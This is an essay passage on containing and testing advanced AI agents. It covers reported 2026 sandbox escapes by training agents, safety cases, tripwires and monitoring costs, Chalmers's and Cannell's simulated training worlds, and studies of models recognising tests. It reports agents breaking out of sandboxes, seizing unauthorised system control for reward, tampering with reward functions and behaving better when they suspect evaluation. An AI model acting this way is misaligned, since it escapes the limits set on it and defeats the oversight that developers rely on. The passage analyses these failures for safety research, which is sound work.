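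OpenAI had written a safety case for this training, which argued from stated assumptions that the training was safe. Two of its assumptions were that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection alone did not end the run. The company then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements the company had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

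Before resuming training, OpenAI had its own agents attack the new defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new setup as an offline world with several layers of isolation.

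Outside reviewers have checked only some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

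The public record is probably incomplete. Fortune (2026) noted in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Most known cases are ones that companies noticed and chose to report, so nobody can work out from them how often sandboxes fail.

### Does the agent stay weak for long enough?

Byrnes hopes the agent will have the right motive before it can escape. The 2026 agents could find flaws in commercial software that its makers had missed. A computer can check whether one program has broken into another, so an infant agent could learn to break into programs from simple rewards long before it learned the intended concept.

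They could reduce this risk by choosing what the agent learns first. An agent that has spent its infancy watching people cook, with no command line and no manuals, would have little chance to learn about operating systems. But it would still learn to exploit any weakness that its rewards led it to. Suppose the kitchen robot is behind a gate with a loose latch, and a jar of sugar is on the other side. The robot bumps into the gate, the latch slips, and the sensor detects sugar. With a learning rate of 0.5 and nothing else of value nearby, the value of pushing the gate rises from 0 to 0.5, and after a second success to 0.75. The robot is learning to escape without any concept of a gate or of being confined.

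In a similar case during OpenAI's training, an agent had to set the time on a post, but the page provided no way to do it. The agent searched its surroundings, gained control of parts of the system it was not supposed to touch, changed the time from there, and received a positive reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack on Hugging Face and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on. The calculation above, with 1 failure in 10,000 runs, is too optimistic for a learning agent because each rewarded success makes the next more likely.

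Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulated tests, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it also tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This suggests that designers can make a sandbox more secure by removing rewards for cheating inside it.

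That takes a lot of work. In the spring, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. In February, after signs of cheating, it had discarded three days of training and gone back to an earlier copy of the model. Designers of an infant agent could also go back to an earlier copy, as long as they noticed the problem in time and the agent had done nothing irreversible outside the sandbox.

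Penalties for escaping are less dependable. OpenAI said its reward signal already correctly penalised the behaviour in the September incident, but the agent did it anyway. Penalties that depend on detection can also teach an agent to avoid being caught, so Anthropic changed the monitor it uses during training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

When OpenAI gave its models the same instructions and software that they have in its products, their tendency to attack other systems during the security test dropped by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. An infant agent would not benefit from such instructions, because it can't follow an instruction to stay within bounds until it has some concept of bounds. Its sandbox may therefore have to be stronger than one for a language model with the same technical skill.

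### The access that learning requires

OpenAI had given its agents a computer with a command line and, for some tasks, a browser or a way to install software. It had deliberately kept them from contacting public software sources directly and provided an internal service instead, which became their main way out of the sandbox. The company writes that its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on what it understood of the threat at the time. A sandbox without the service would have closed this route, but the agents could not have practised some of the tasks OpenAI wanted them to learn.

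An infant agent in passive learning needs much less. Its programmers can copy years of video onto a disk, carry the disk to an isolated computer and let the world-model learn to predict the video. Only measurements of how training is going have to leave the computer. Once the agent acts, it needs surroundings that respond to it, and each service that responds is a possible way out. Designers can replace some of these services with offline copies, as OpenAI did with the web. But the September agent had an offline copy and still looked for a way out when the copy didn't contain the answer.

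The conflict between security and learning is harder to resolve when an agent must learn about people. Babcock and colleagues suggest withholding information about psychology, the researchers and the container from an AGI, because it could use this information to manipulate people or escape. But they point out that an agent needs information about people's preferences to learn human values, and that the same information helps it manipulate them. They suggest that some of this information might be enough for learning values but not for manipulation, though they expect that in practice designers will have to give up much of the secrecy and rely on other barriers.

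The conflict is particularly sharp for Byrnes's proposal to reward an agent for people's approval, because that agent has to deal with live people. Each conversation gives it practice in predicting what will please them, and some of them may be able to open the sandbox. Designers could let the agent talk only to people who have no control over the sandbox, and forbid those people to carry out technical requests. The agent would then find it harder to persuade somebody to open the sandbox, though it could still ask one of these people to pass on a harmless-looking message to somebody who can.

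### Whether developers will pay for it

Byrnes wants a sandbox that barely slows programmers down, but the security measures used in 2026 were far more burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. Monitoring alone used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. These measures are medium containment in Babcock and colleagues' terms, a level they expected responsible researchers to accept even under competition.

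The delays may matter more than the computing costs. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The September pause lasted 11 days. If Byrnes is right in guessing that training a brain-like AGI would take a couple of weeks, a competitor that ignored such a pause could complete most or all of a training run before the pause ended.

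Still, both companies accepted these drawbacks, which is some evidence against the most cynical view of developers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had also paused internal access to a long-running model earlier in the year, after the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. But the largest pauses came after agents had reached outside systems, and before that, staff had seen an alarm and let the test continue. Anthropic found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that developers might ignore or disable tripwires because they mistook real warnings for false ones.

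Some of these mistakes might be less likely if the sandbox automatically stopped a run whenever a tripwire fired, and required somebody to justify restarting it. Programmers would accept this only if false alarms were rare. Suppose a company makes 10,000 runs a day, one of which involves a real escape attempt. If the tripwire fires wrongly in 1 per cent of the others, the sandbox would stop about 100 harmless runs for each dangerous one. With a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, it would stop about one.

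OpenAI and Anthropic also have security staff who can respond to alarms at night, and models that can search their defences for flaws. The developers of a brain-like AGI might have neither. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, they could be a few people with a gaming GPU, no security training and no budget for monitoring. They would probably use the default settings of whatever sandbox came with their training software.

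## Could an agent be raised and tested in a simulated world?

A simulated training world is a virtual place with its own landscape, objects and inhabitants. An agent that deals with real people might persuade one of them to open its sandbox, but if it deals only with simulated characters, none of them can let it out. It can also have accidents there without hurting anyone. Researchers could watch an agent grow up in this world and see how it treats others before allowing anything like it near real people.

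### From leakproof worlds to simboxes

The philosopher David Chalmers presented this idea in a talk in 2009 and a paper in 2010. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009) lists four rules from the talk: researchers should create AI in simulated worlds, provide "no red pills" (ways out, as in the film *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slowly. Chalmers thought that simulated evolution was the most likely route to superhuman AI, and that a virtual world was also the safest place for it.

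In a "leakproof" world, nothing that happened inside could affect anything outside. Chalmers conceded that this was impossible, or at least pointless, because researchers learn nothing from a simulation they can't observe, and whatever they observe can influence them. An AI that understood human psychology could behave in ways that made its observers want to release it. He therefore wanted to stop information leaking in as well. He argued that researchers should not talk to the AI or give it human texts, and should leave as few signs as possible that anyone had designed its world. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly do so anyway, but that these rules would probably give people time to study weaker systems. Byrnes asks for much the same from a sandbox.

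Chalmers also suggested running the agents' minds separately from the physics of their world, as many games do. An agent that examined a body in such a world would find no brain in it, and would probably conclude that minds are not made of matter. It also could not tinker with its own program.

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who proposed matching proxy signals to learned concepts, turned the idea into a method for developing AGI. He calls his simulated worlds "simboxes", short for simulation sandboxes. Chalmers had imagined observing AI systems in a virtual world and, if they seemed benign, gradually giving those same systems access to the real world. Cannell mainly wants to test designs, including the agent's architecture and its innate drives. Researchers would raise agents of one design in a simbox, measure how they turned out, improve the design and try again. When a design was good enough,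 they would use it to train a new agent in the real world.

The earliest simboxes could be about as complex as the block-building video game *Minecraft*. Later ones would be historical or fantasy worlds with their own books, history and magic. Their inhabitants could know about anything that fitted the setting, such as farming, trade, kings or spells, but would know nothing about modern science, machine learning or the developers. Like Chalmers, Cannell would keep minds separate from matter, and the physics of his worlds would not make computers possible. Designers could use magic, such as a staff that could burn down a town, to test how an agent handled dangerous power without suggesting to it that a machine might simulate a world.

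Keeping the agents ignorant protects both the test and the developers. An agent that knew it was in a simulation might behave well only until its release. It would also have a reason to look for flaws in the software and to influence whoever was watching. If it knew the developers could change its goals, it might resist them, as the AGI that wanted to cure cancer did. Cannell says the agents shouldn't even have the concept of a utility function, the mathematical description of what an agent wants.

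### Measuring how an agent treats others

Cannell wants to select designs for the product of their intelligence and their measurable altruism. A simulation makes altruism easier to measure, because the program can store every character's reward as a number. Suppose an agent gives up 3 units of its own reward when that brings a neighbour 6, but refuses when it would bring the neighbour only 4. If the agent multiplies the neighbour's reward by some weight w, it helps when

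w × neighbour's gain > own cost

The first choice implies that w is more than 0.5, and the second that it is less than 0.75. An agent that cared about its neighbour as much as itself would have a weight of 1.

But an agent that expected a favour in return would make the same choices. Researchers would need to repeat the test with a neighbour who was about to leave forever, and again after the agent had become too powerful for anyone to punish. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Cannell's proposal, said the test was whether an agent would help others or conquer the world. Cannell answered that it might do both, since a well-meaning agent could take over to stop a worse one from doing so. He thought the real test was how the agent behaves after taking over.

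Multiplying the two scores can let high intelligence make up for lower altruism. With invented scores between 0 and 1, a design with 0.95 for intelligence and 0.5 for altruism gets 0.475, and beats a design with 0.6 and 0.75, which gets 0.45. A minimum score for altruism, like Byrnes's minimum standards, would prevent this. Cannell describes a design fit to leave the simulation as reasonably safe and altruistic, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

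Researchers also have to decide how many successful runs are enough. If they raised 30 agents separately and all of them behaved well, then at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the design could still fail almost 10 per cent of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent at that level, they would need 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99^299 is about 0.05. A hundred agents that shared their weights in a single run would not count as a hundred tests, since they would probably have the same faults.

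### What a simulated childhood would cost

Cannell expects an AGI to need about 20 years of experience. He thinks developers could compress this about a hundredfold by running many agents in parallel and combining what they learn in shared weights, so the training would take

20 years × 52 weeks ÷ 100 ≈ 10 weeks

Running one agent a hundred times faster would have the same effect, but he doubts that the first AGI will think much faster than real time. He says a high-end GPU has roughly enough computing power for a brain-sized model but far too little memory. Sharing one set of weights among many agents therefore makes sense anyway, and it gives the simbox a population.

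He estimates the computing cost by assuming that a brain-sized model needs 10^16 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. The total is 10^25 operations, which he estimated in 2022 would take one GPU 300 years and cost less than $10 million. He argues that developers will need some number of experimental runs, N, to get AGI right in any case. If they do all of these in simboxes and then one more in the real world, the total is N + 1. With 20 experiments, the extra run adds only 5 per cent to the cost.

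This assumes that the experiments needed to make the agent intelligent will also be enough to show that it is kind. One reader objected that researchers would have to vary the worlds, the starting conditions and the populations, which would take many more runs. At $10 million each, the 299 successful runs would cost about $3 billion. With enough hardware they could all take place at once, but every improvement to the design would mean starting again and waiting another ten weeks. If Byrnes is right about two-week training runs, a less careful competitor could complete five in that time.

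Running agents in parallel also shortens their lives. A hundred agents that each live for ten weeks have about 20 years of experience between them, but none has kept a promise for a year or carried out a five-year plan. Such short lives would hardly test the long-term preferences that lead to instrumental convergence. Designers could start some agents in the middle of a life, with existing friendships and grudges, or let some runs continue for years, though longer runs would lose most of the time saved by parallel training.

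### Where the world's culture would come from

The same reader's deeper objection is that AI training is relatively quick today because humanity has already produced the data. A simbox can't use the internet, which is full of information about people, computers and machine learning. Its inhabitants would have to create their own culture, and the reader thought this would take an effort closer to simulating a civilisation than a single agent.

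Cannell replied that the agent needs no data apart from its own experiences in the simulated world. The human brain's architecture has hardly changed in the last few thousand years, so he sees no reason an agent would need modern surroundings to become intelligent. He also thinks building the world would take few resources compared with running the minds in it, since fantasy games already have detailed and mostly consistent settings. Designers could include a lot of real human culture, as long as they filtered out modern knowledge and anything else that didn't fit.

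The answer depends on how much data the agent needs. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years, or about 2,200 books of 100,000 words each. Developers could probably collect or write that much suitable material. Large language models train on trillions of words, roughly ten thousand times as many, and filtered historical texts could not supply nearly enough. Cannell's reply is convincing for an agent that learns as efficiently as a person, but not for one that learns like today's language models. He accepts this distinction and asks readers to think of DeepMind's progress from Atari games towards richer simulated worlds instead of language models.

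One of his examples supports the objection. VPT, an OpenAI program, learned to play *Minecraft* from the equivalent of about ten years of play, most of it from online videos of people playing the game. It learned mainly from recorded human behaviour, even though it had a simulated world to act in.

McCluskey wonders how much fiction security-minded people would have to write to fill many such worlds. Language models could now write most of it, but because they learned from modern text, they might include modern ideas, such as a wizard debugging his spells. Someone would have to check the books before the agents read them.

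### Realism against containment

McCluskey's main concern is that a world realistic enough to test an agent properly may also help it escape. A small village would probably be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but researchers would need a larger society to see how the agent treated outsiders. He also worries that an agent might be less ambitious in a world with few resources than in ours. If resources seemed unlimited, though, the agent might try to use far more than the computer could simulate and discover something was wrong with its world. McCluskey expects that the developers would build in an automatic shutdown for this, partly because they would lack the computing power to do anything else.

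Cannell thinks the size of a simulated world is a smaller problem than it seems. Games already generate scenery only when a player reaches it, so a simulated world can look as big as the real one with little extra computing. Most of the computing goes into running the agents' minds, and parallel training already provides a population of agents. He doesn't see why testing an agent's values should need a more realistic world than developing its intelligence does, except that the test needs enough other agents to cooperate and compete with.

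But the quality of those other agents matters. To save computing power, designers might fill a city with simple characters who repeat a few phrases, and an observant agent would learn that how it treated them made little difference. If it then pushed the characters aside, researchers might reject a design that would have been kind to real people. They might also approve an agent that was kind to anything shaped like a person, even things without feelings, which could lead to the mistakes about teddy bears that Byrnes describes.

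Leaving computers out of the simulated world makes it safer, but also rules out some important tests, such as whether the agent would copy itself to other machines. McCluskey particularly wants to know how it would treat people who wanted to transfer their minds to a computer. The agent might pressure them into it, or produce copies that looked like happy people but lacked something essential. Cannell agrees that this matters and thinks later simboxes could include something similar, though he admits this may be harder without computers.

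It would also be difficult to test what happens when an agent becomes more intelligent. Suppose an agent in the simulation brews a potion that is meant to double its intelligence. Cannell suggests that the researchers could respond by giving it a better algorithm, but they can give it only algorithms they already have. An agent that later discovered a much better one in the real world would be more capable than any they had tested. McCluskey sees a less than 1 per cent chance that a design would lead to explosive self-improvement outside a simbox but not inside one, though he says the question deserves more thought. Cannell thinks brains are already close to the limits of efficiency, which would leave little room for such a jump.

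McCluskey is fairly confident that researchers could keep an agent inside a simbox if that were their top priority. He is moderately worried about cases where they have to trade containment off against other goals, such as making the simulated world more realistic.

### Lessons that fit only the simulation

An agent can behave well in a simulation for a reason that doesn't apply outside it. Suppose the graphics software in a simulated kitchen draws a faint red outline around any character in pain. A robot trained there may learn to value making the outlines disappear. It would help every injured character and pass every test without deceiving its testers. In a real kitchen, it would ignore a man with a burned hand, because he has no outline.

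Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a simple version of this failure in 2022. They trained an agent to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still avoid the obstacles, but it had learned to pursue the wrong thing. Putting the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

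Robotics engineers use the same remedy, called domain randomisation. They vary the friction, weights, lighting and sensor noise in a simulation so that the robot can't rely on any particular value. In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, and the real hand solved the hardest scrambles about 20 per cent of the time. In 2023, researchers in Zurich trained a racing drone in a simulator they had corrected with a little data from real flights. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. The humanoid and drone controllers from the 2026 work on safe exploration also transferred directly to hardware.

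These results show that skills learned in a simulation can work in the real world, but movement is a favourable case. Engineers know which physical quantities to vary, and a robot that has learned the wrong thing usually falls over or crashes. Nobody has a similar list of what to vary when training an agent to be kind. Cannell would use several worlds and scenarios to make his agents more robust, which would help with anything that differed between them. But if the same graphics software drew red outlines in all of them, the tests would not reveal the robot's mistake.

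### An agent that suspects a test

An agent may also understand what its testers want and do it only while it thinks they are watching. More varied training worlds might not prevent this, because the agent could learn to recognise tests in general. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness", and most of the evidence for it comes from language models.

In a 2025 study of the problem, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a wide range of tests. But models took fewer covert actions when they believed their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

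Other models have openly discussed such suspicions. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Apollo Research found in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could recognise tests when directly asked. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about every transcript. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models' results ranged from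 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

The models also mistook many real conversations for tests. In a separate experiment with six models, real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 received an average score of 0.41, while those written by GPT and Gemini models received 0.53 and 0.60. Ideally, all three scores would have been close to zero. A model this unreliable would risk being caught if it misbehaved whenever it thought nobody was testing it, but it might also treat a real situation as an exercise. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it expects no consequences. When Anthropic's models broke into real systems in 2026, they had been falsely told they were offline, which would have given them a reason to expect none.

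The researchers in this experiment deliberately tried to bring out the ability they measured. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and its behaviour may not change even if it does. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this unspoken recognition in six models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separated the two situations. They then checked whether it also separated ordinary conversations from questions in an honesty test.

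At the best layer, the internal signal scored above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. However, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. The signal also barely predicted which answers would contain one, so researchers can't assume that a model has noticed nothing just because it doesn't mention a test. Pushing the models' activity towards the "test" side made them mention tests more often, which suggests that the signal has some effect on what they write.

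The 0.7 figure comes from each model's best-performing layer, and some layers did worse than guessing. Test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style, so the models may partly have been distinguishing two kinds of writing. But a model could also use those differences to behave well only during tests.

Suspicion of this kind has already affected safety testing. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

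### Would a naive agent avoid the problem?

The models in these studies had all read about tests. Heidari and colleagues examined two of the models at several stages of training and found that the internal distinction already existed when the models had learned only to predict text. Training them as assistants strengthened it, and further training left it almost unchanged. Developers therefore can't expect a language model to become suspicious only late in its training. An agent raised in a fantasy world has a much better chance of remaining unaware, because it has never read about AI laboratories, safety tests or computers.

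Some sceptics expect a capable agent to work out that its world is simulated, for example because its markets behave oddly or it can't explain its own origins. McCluskey finds this far-fetched. People can't tell a real stock market from a fake one unless they know real ones well, and the agent would never have seen a real one. Humans don't fully understand their own origins either, and a world with magic could include a coherent story about where the agents came from.

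The software itself may be more likely to reveal the simulation. One reader of Wood's article noted that many ordinary programs have detected that they were running inside a simulated computer. He also expected that operators would constantly have to adjust a world in which an AI could grow up. An agent might notice that rivers sometimes stopped for a second, or that a dead friend was alive again after the developers restored an earlier copy of the world. Chalmers imagined simulated agents studying the quirks of their world for evidence of incompetent designers.

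An agent can suspect that it is being watched without knowing about computers. It might conclude that gods reward kindness and punish cruelty, and behave well for that reason alone. Even the young kitchen robot learned to prefer rooms without people, though it had no idea what a test was. Researchers could give the agent strong evidence that nobody can see it, or that the gods have gone, and then observe whether it remains kind.

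Keeping the agent naive makes it less useful. An agent raised in a simulated medieval world can't write software, read an X-ray or advise on a contract. It could learn about promises, theft and mercy in a village, but it would have no experience of applying ideas like consent to a drug trial or privacy to a database. Its testers also couldn't see how it would use the skills that now worry them most, such as breaking into computers, because it wouldn't have them.

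In Cannell's plan, the agent that works in the real world is no longer naive, because during its training it can read about simulated worlds, tests and the agents that came before it. The simbox has only shown how agents of the same design turn out without this knowledge. The new agent also starts as an infant, but it can do real damage. Its developers would have good reason to expect it to grow up kind, but they would still need a sandbox and a way to check its values while it learned.

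Chalmers's plan has a different problem. If developers release the same agent they tested, it keeps its old experiences but learns that everyone it knew was part of a simulation. It may then suspect that the real world is a simulation too. That suspicion might make it careful, since it could never be sure that nobody was watching, but it might also lead the agent to decide that real people are only characters.

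### The ethics of creating and deceiving simulated minds

If the agents in a simulated world are conscious, their designers are deceiving them about almost everything and may be making them suffer. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a computer program is conscious. Chalmers thinks programs organised in the right way could be, and if the agents were conscious, he would regard switching off their whole world as a form of genocide. He suggests that researchers who don't like how the agents have turned out could leave them isolated and slow the simulation down while working on other designs.

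Martin Budden, another reader of Wood's article, objected to the whole idea. He called caging an intelligence "repugnant", however comfortable the cage, and was appalled that Chalmers would consider terminating undesirable minds. He also thought the plan would make the agents more dangerous. An AI raised in isolation from people would probably regard them as its jailers, while one raised among them might see them as rather dim-witted parents and feel some affection for them. Wood replied that people would come to feel uneasy about restricting any sufficiently advanced program, however it was made. He took this as a reason to think more carefully about how to create such programs, not to stop creating them.

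Budden wrote this 13 years before Cannell's proposal, but a programme of repeated tests makes the objection more serious. With 100 agents in each of 299 runs, researchers would create almost 30,000 agents to check a single design, though agents with shared weights might count as fewer separate minds. The tests themselves could also cause suffering. For example, to test whether an agent will help someone who is starving, the designers need to include a starving character. A simple scripted character would probably feel nothing but would make the test less realistic, and a more convincing one is more likely to be able to suffer.

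Researchers could reduce the harm by saving the agents instead of deleting them, keeping hardships short, and using simple characters wherever the test allowed. The deception would be harder to avoid, since the test depends on it. They could tell a saved agent the truth later, once they knew enough about its design to talk to it safely. The agent they eventually trained in the real world would probably find out too, because it could read about how they had treated its predecessors.
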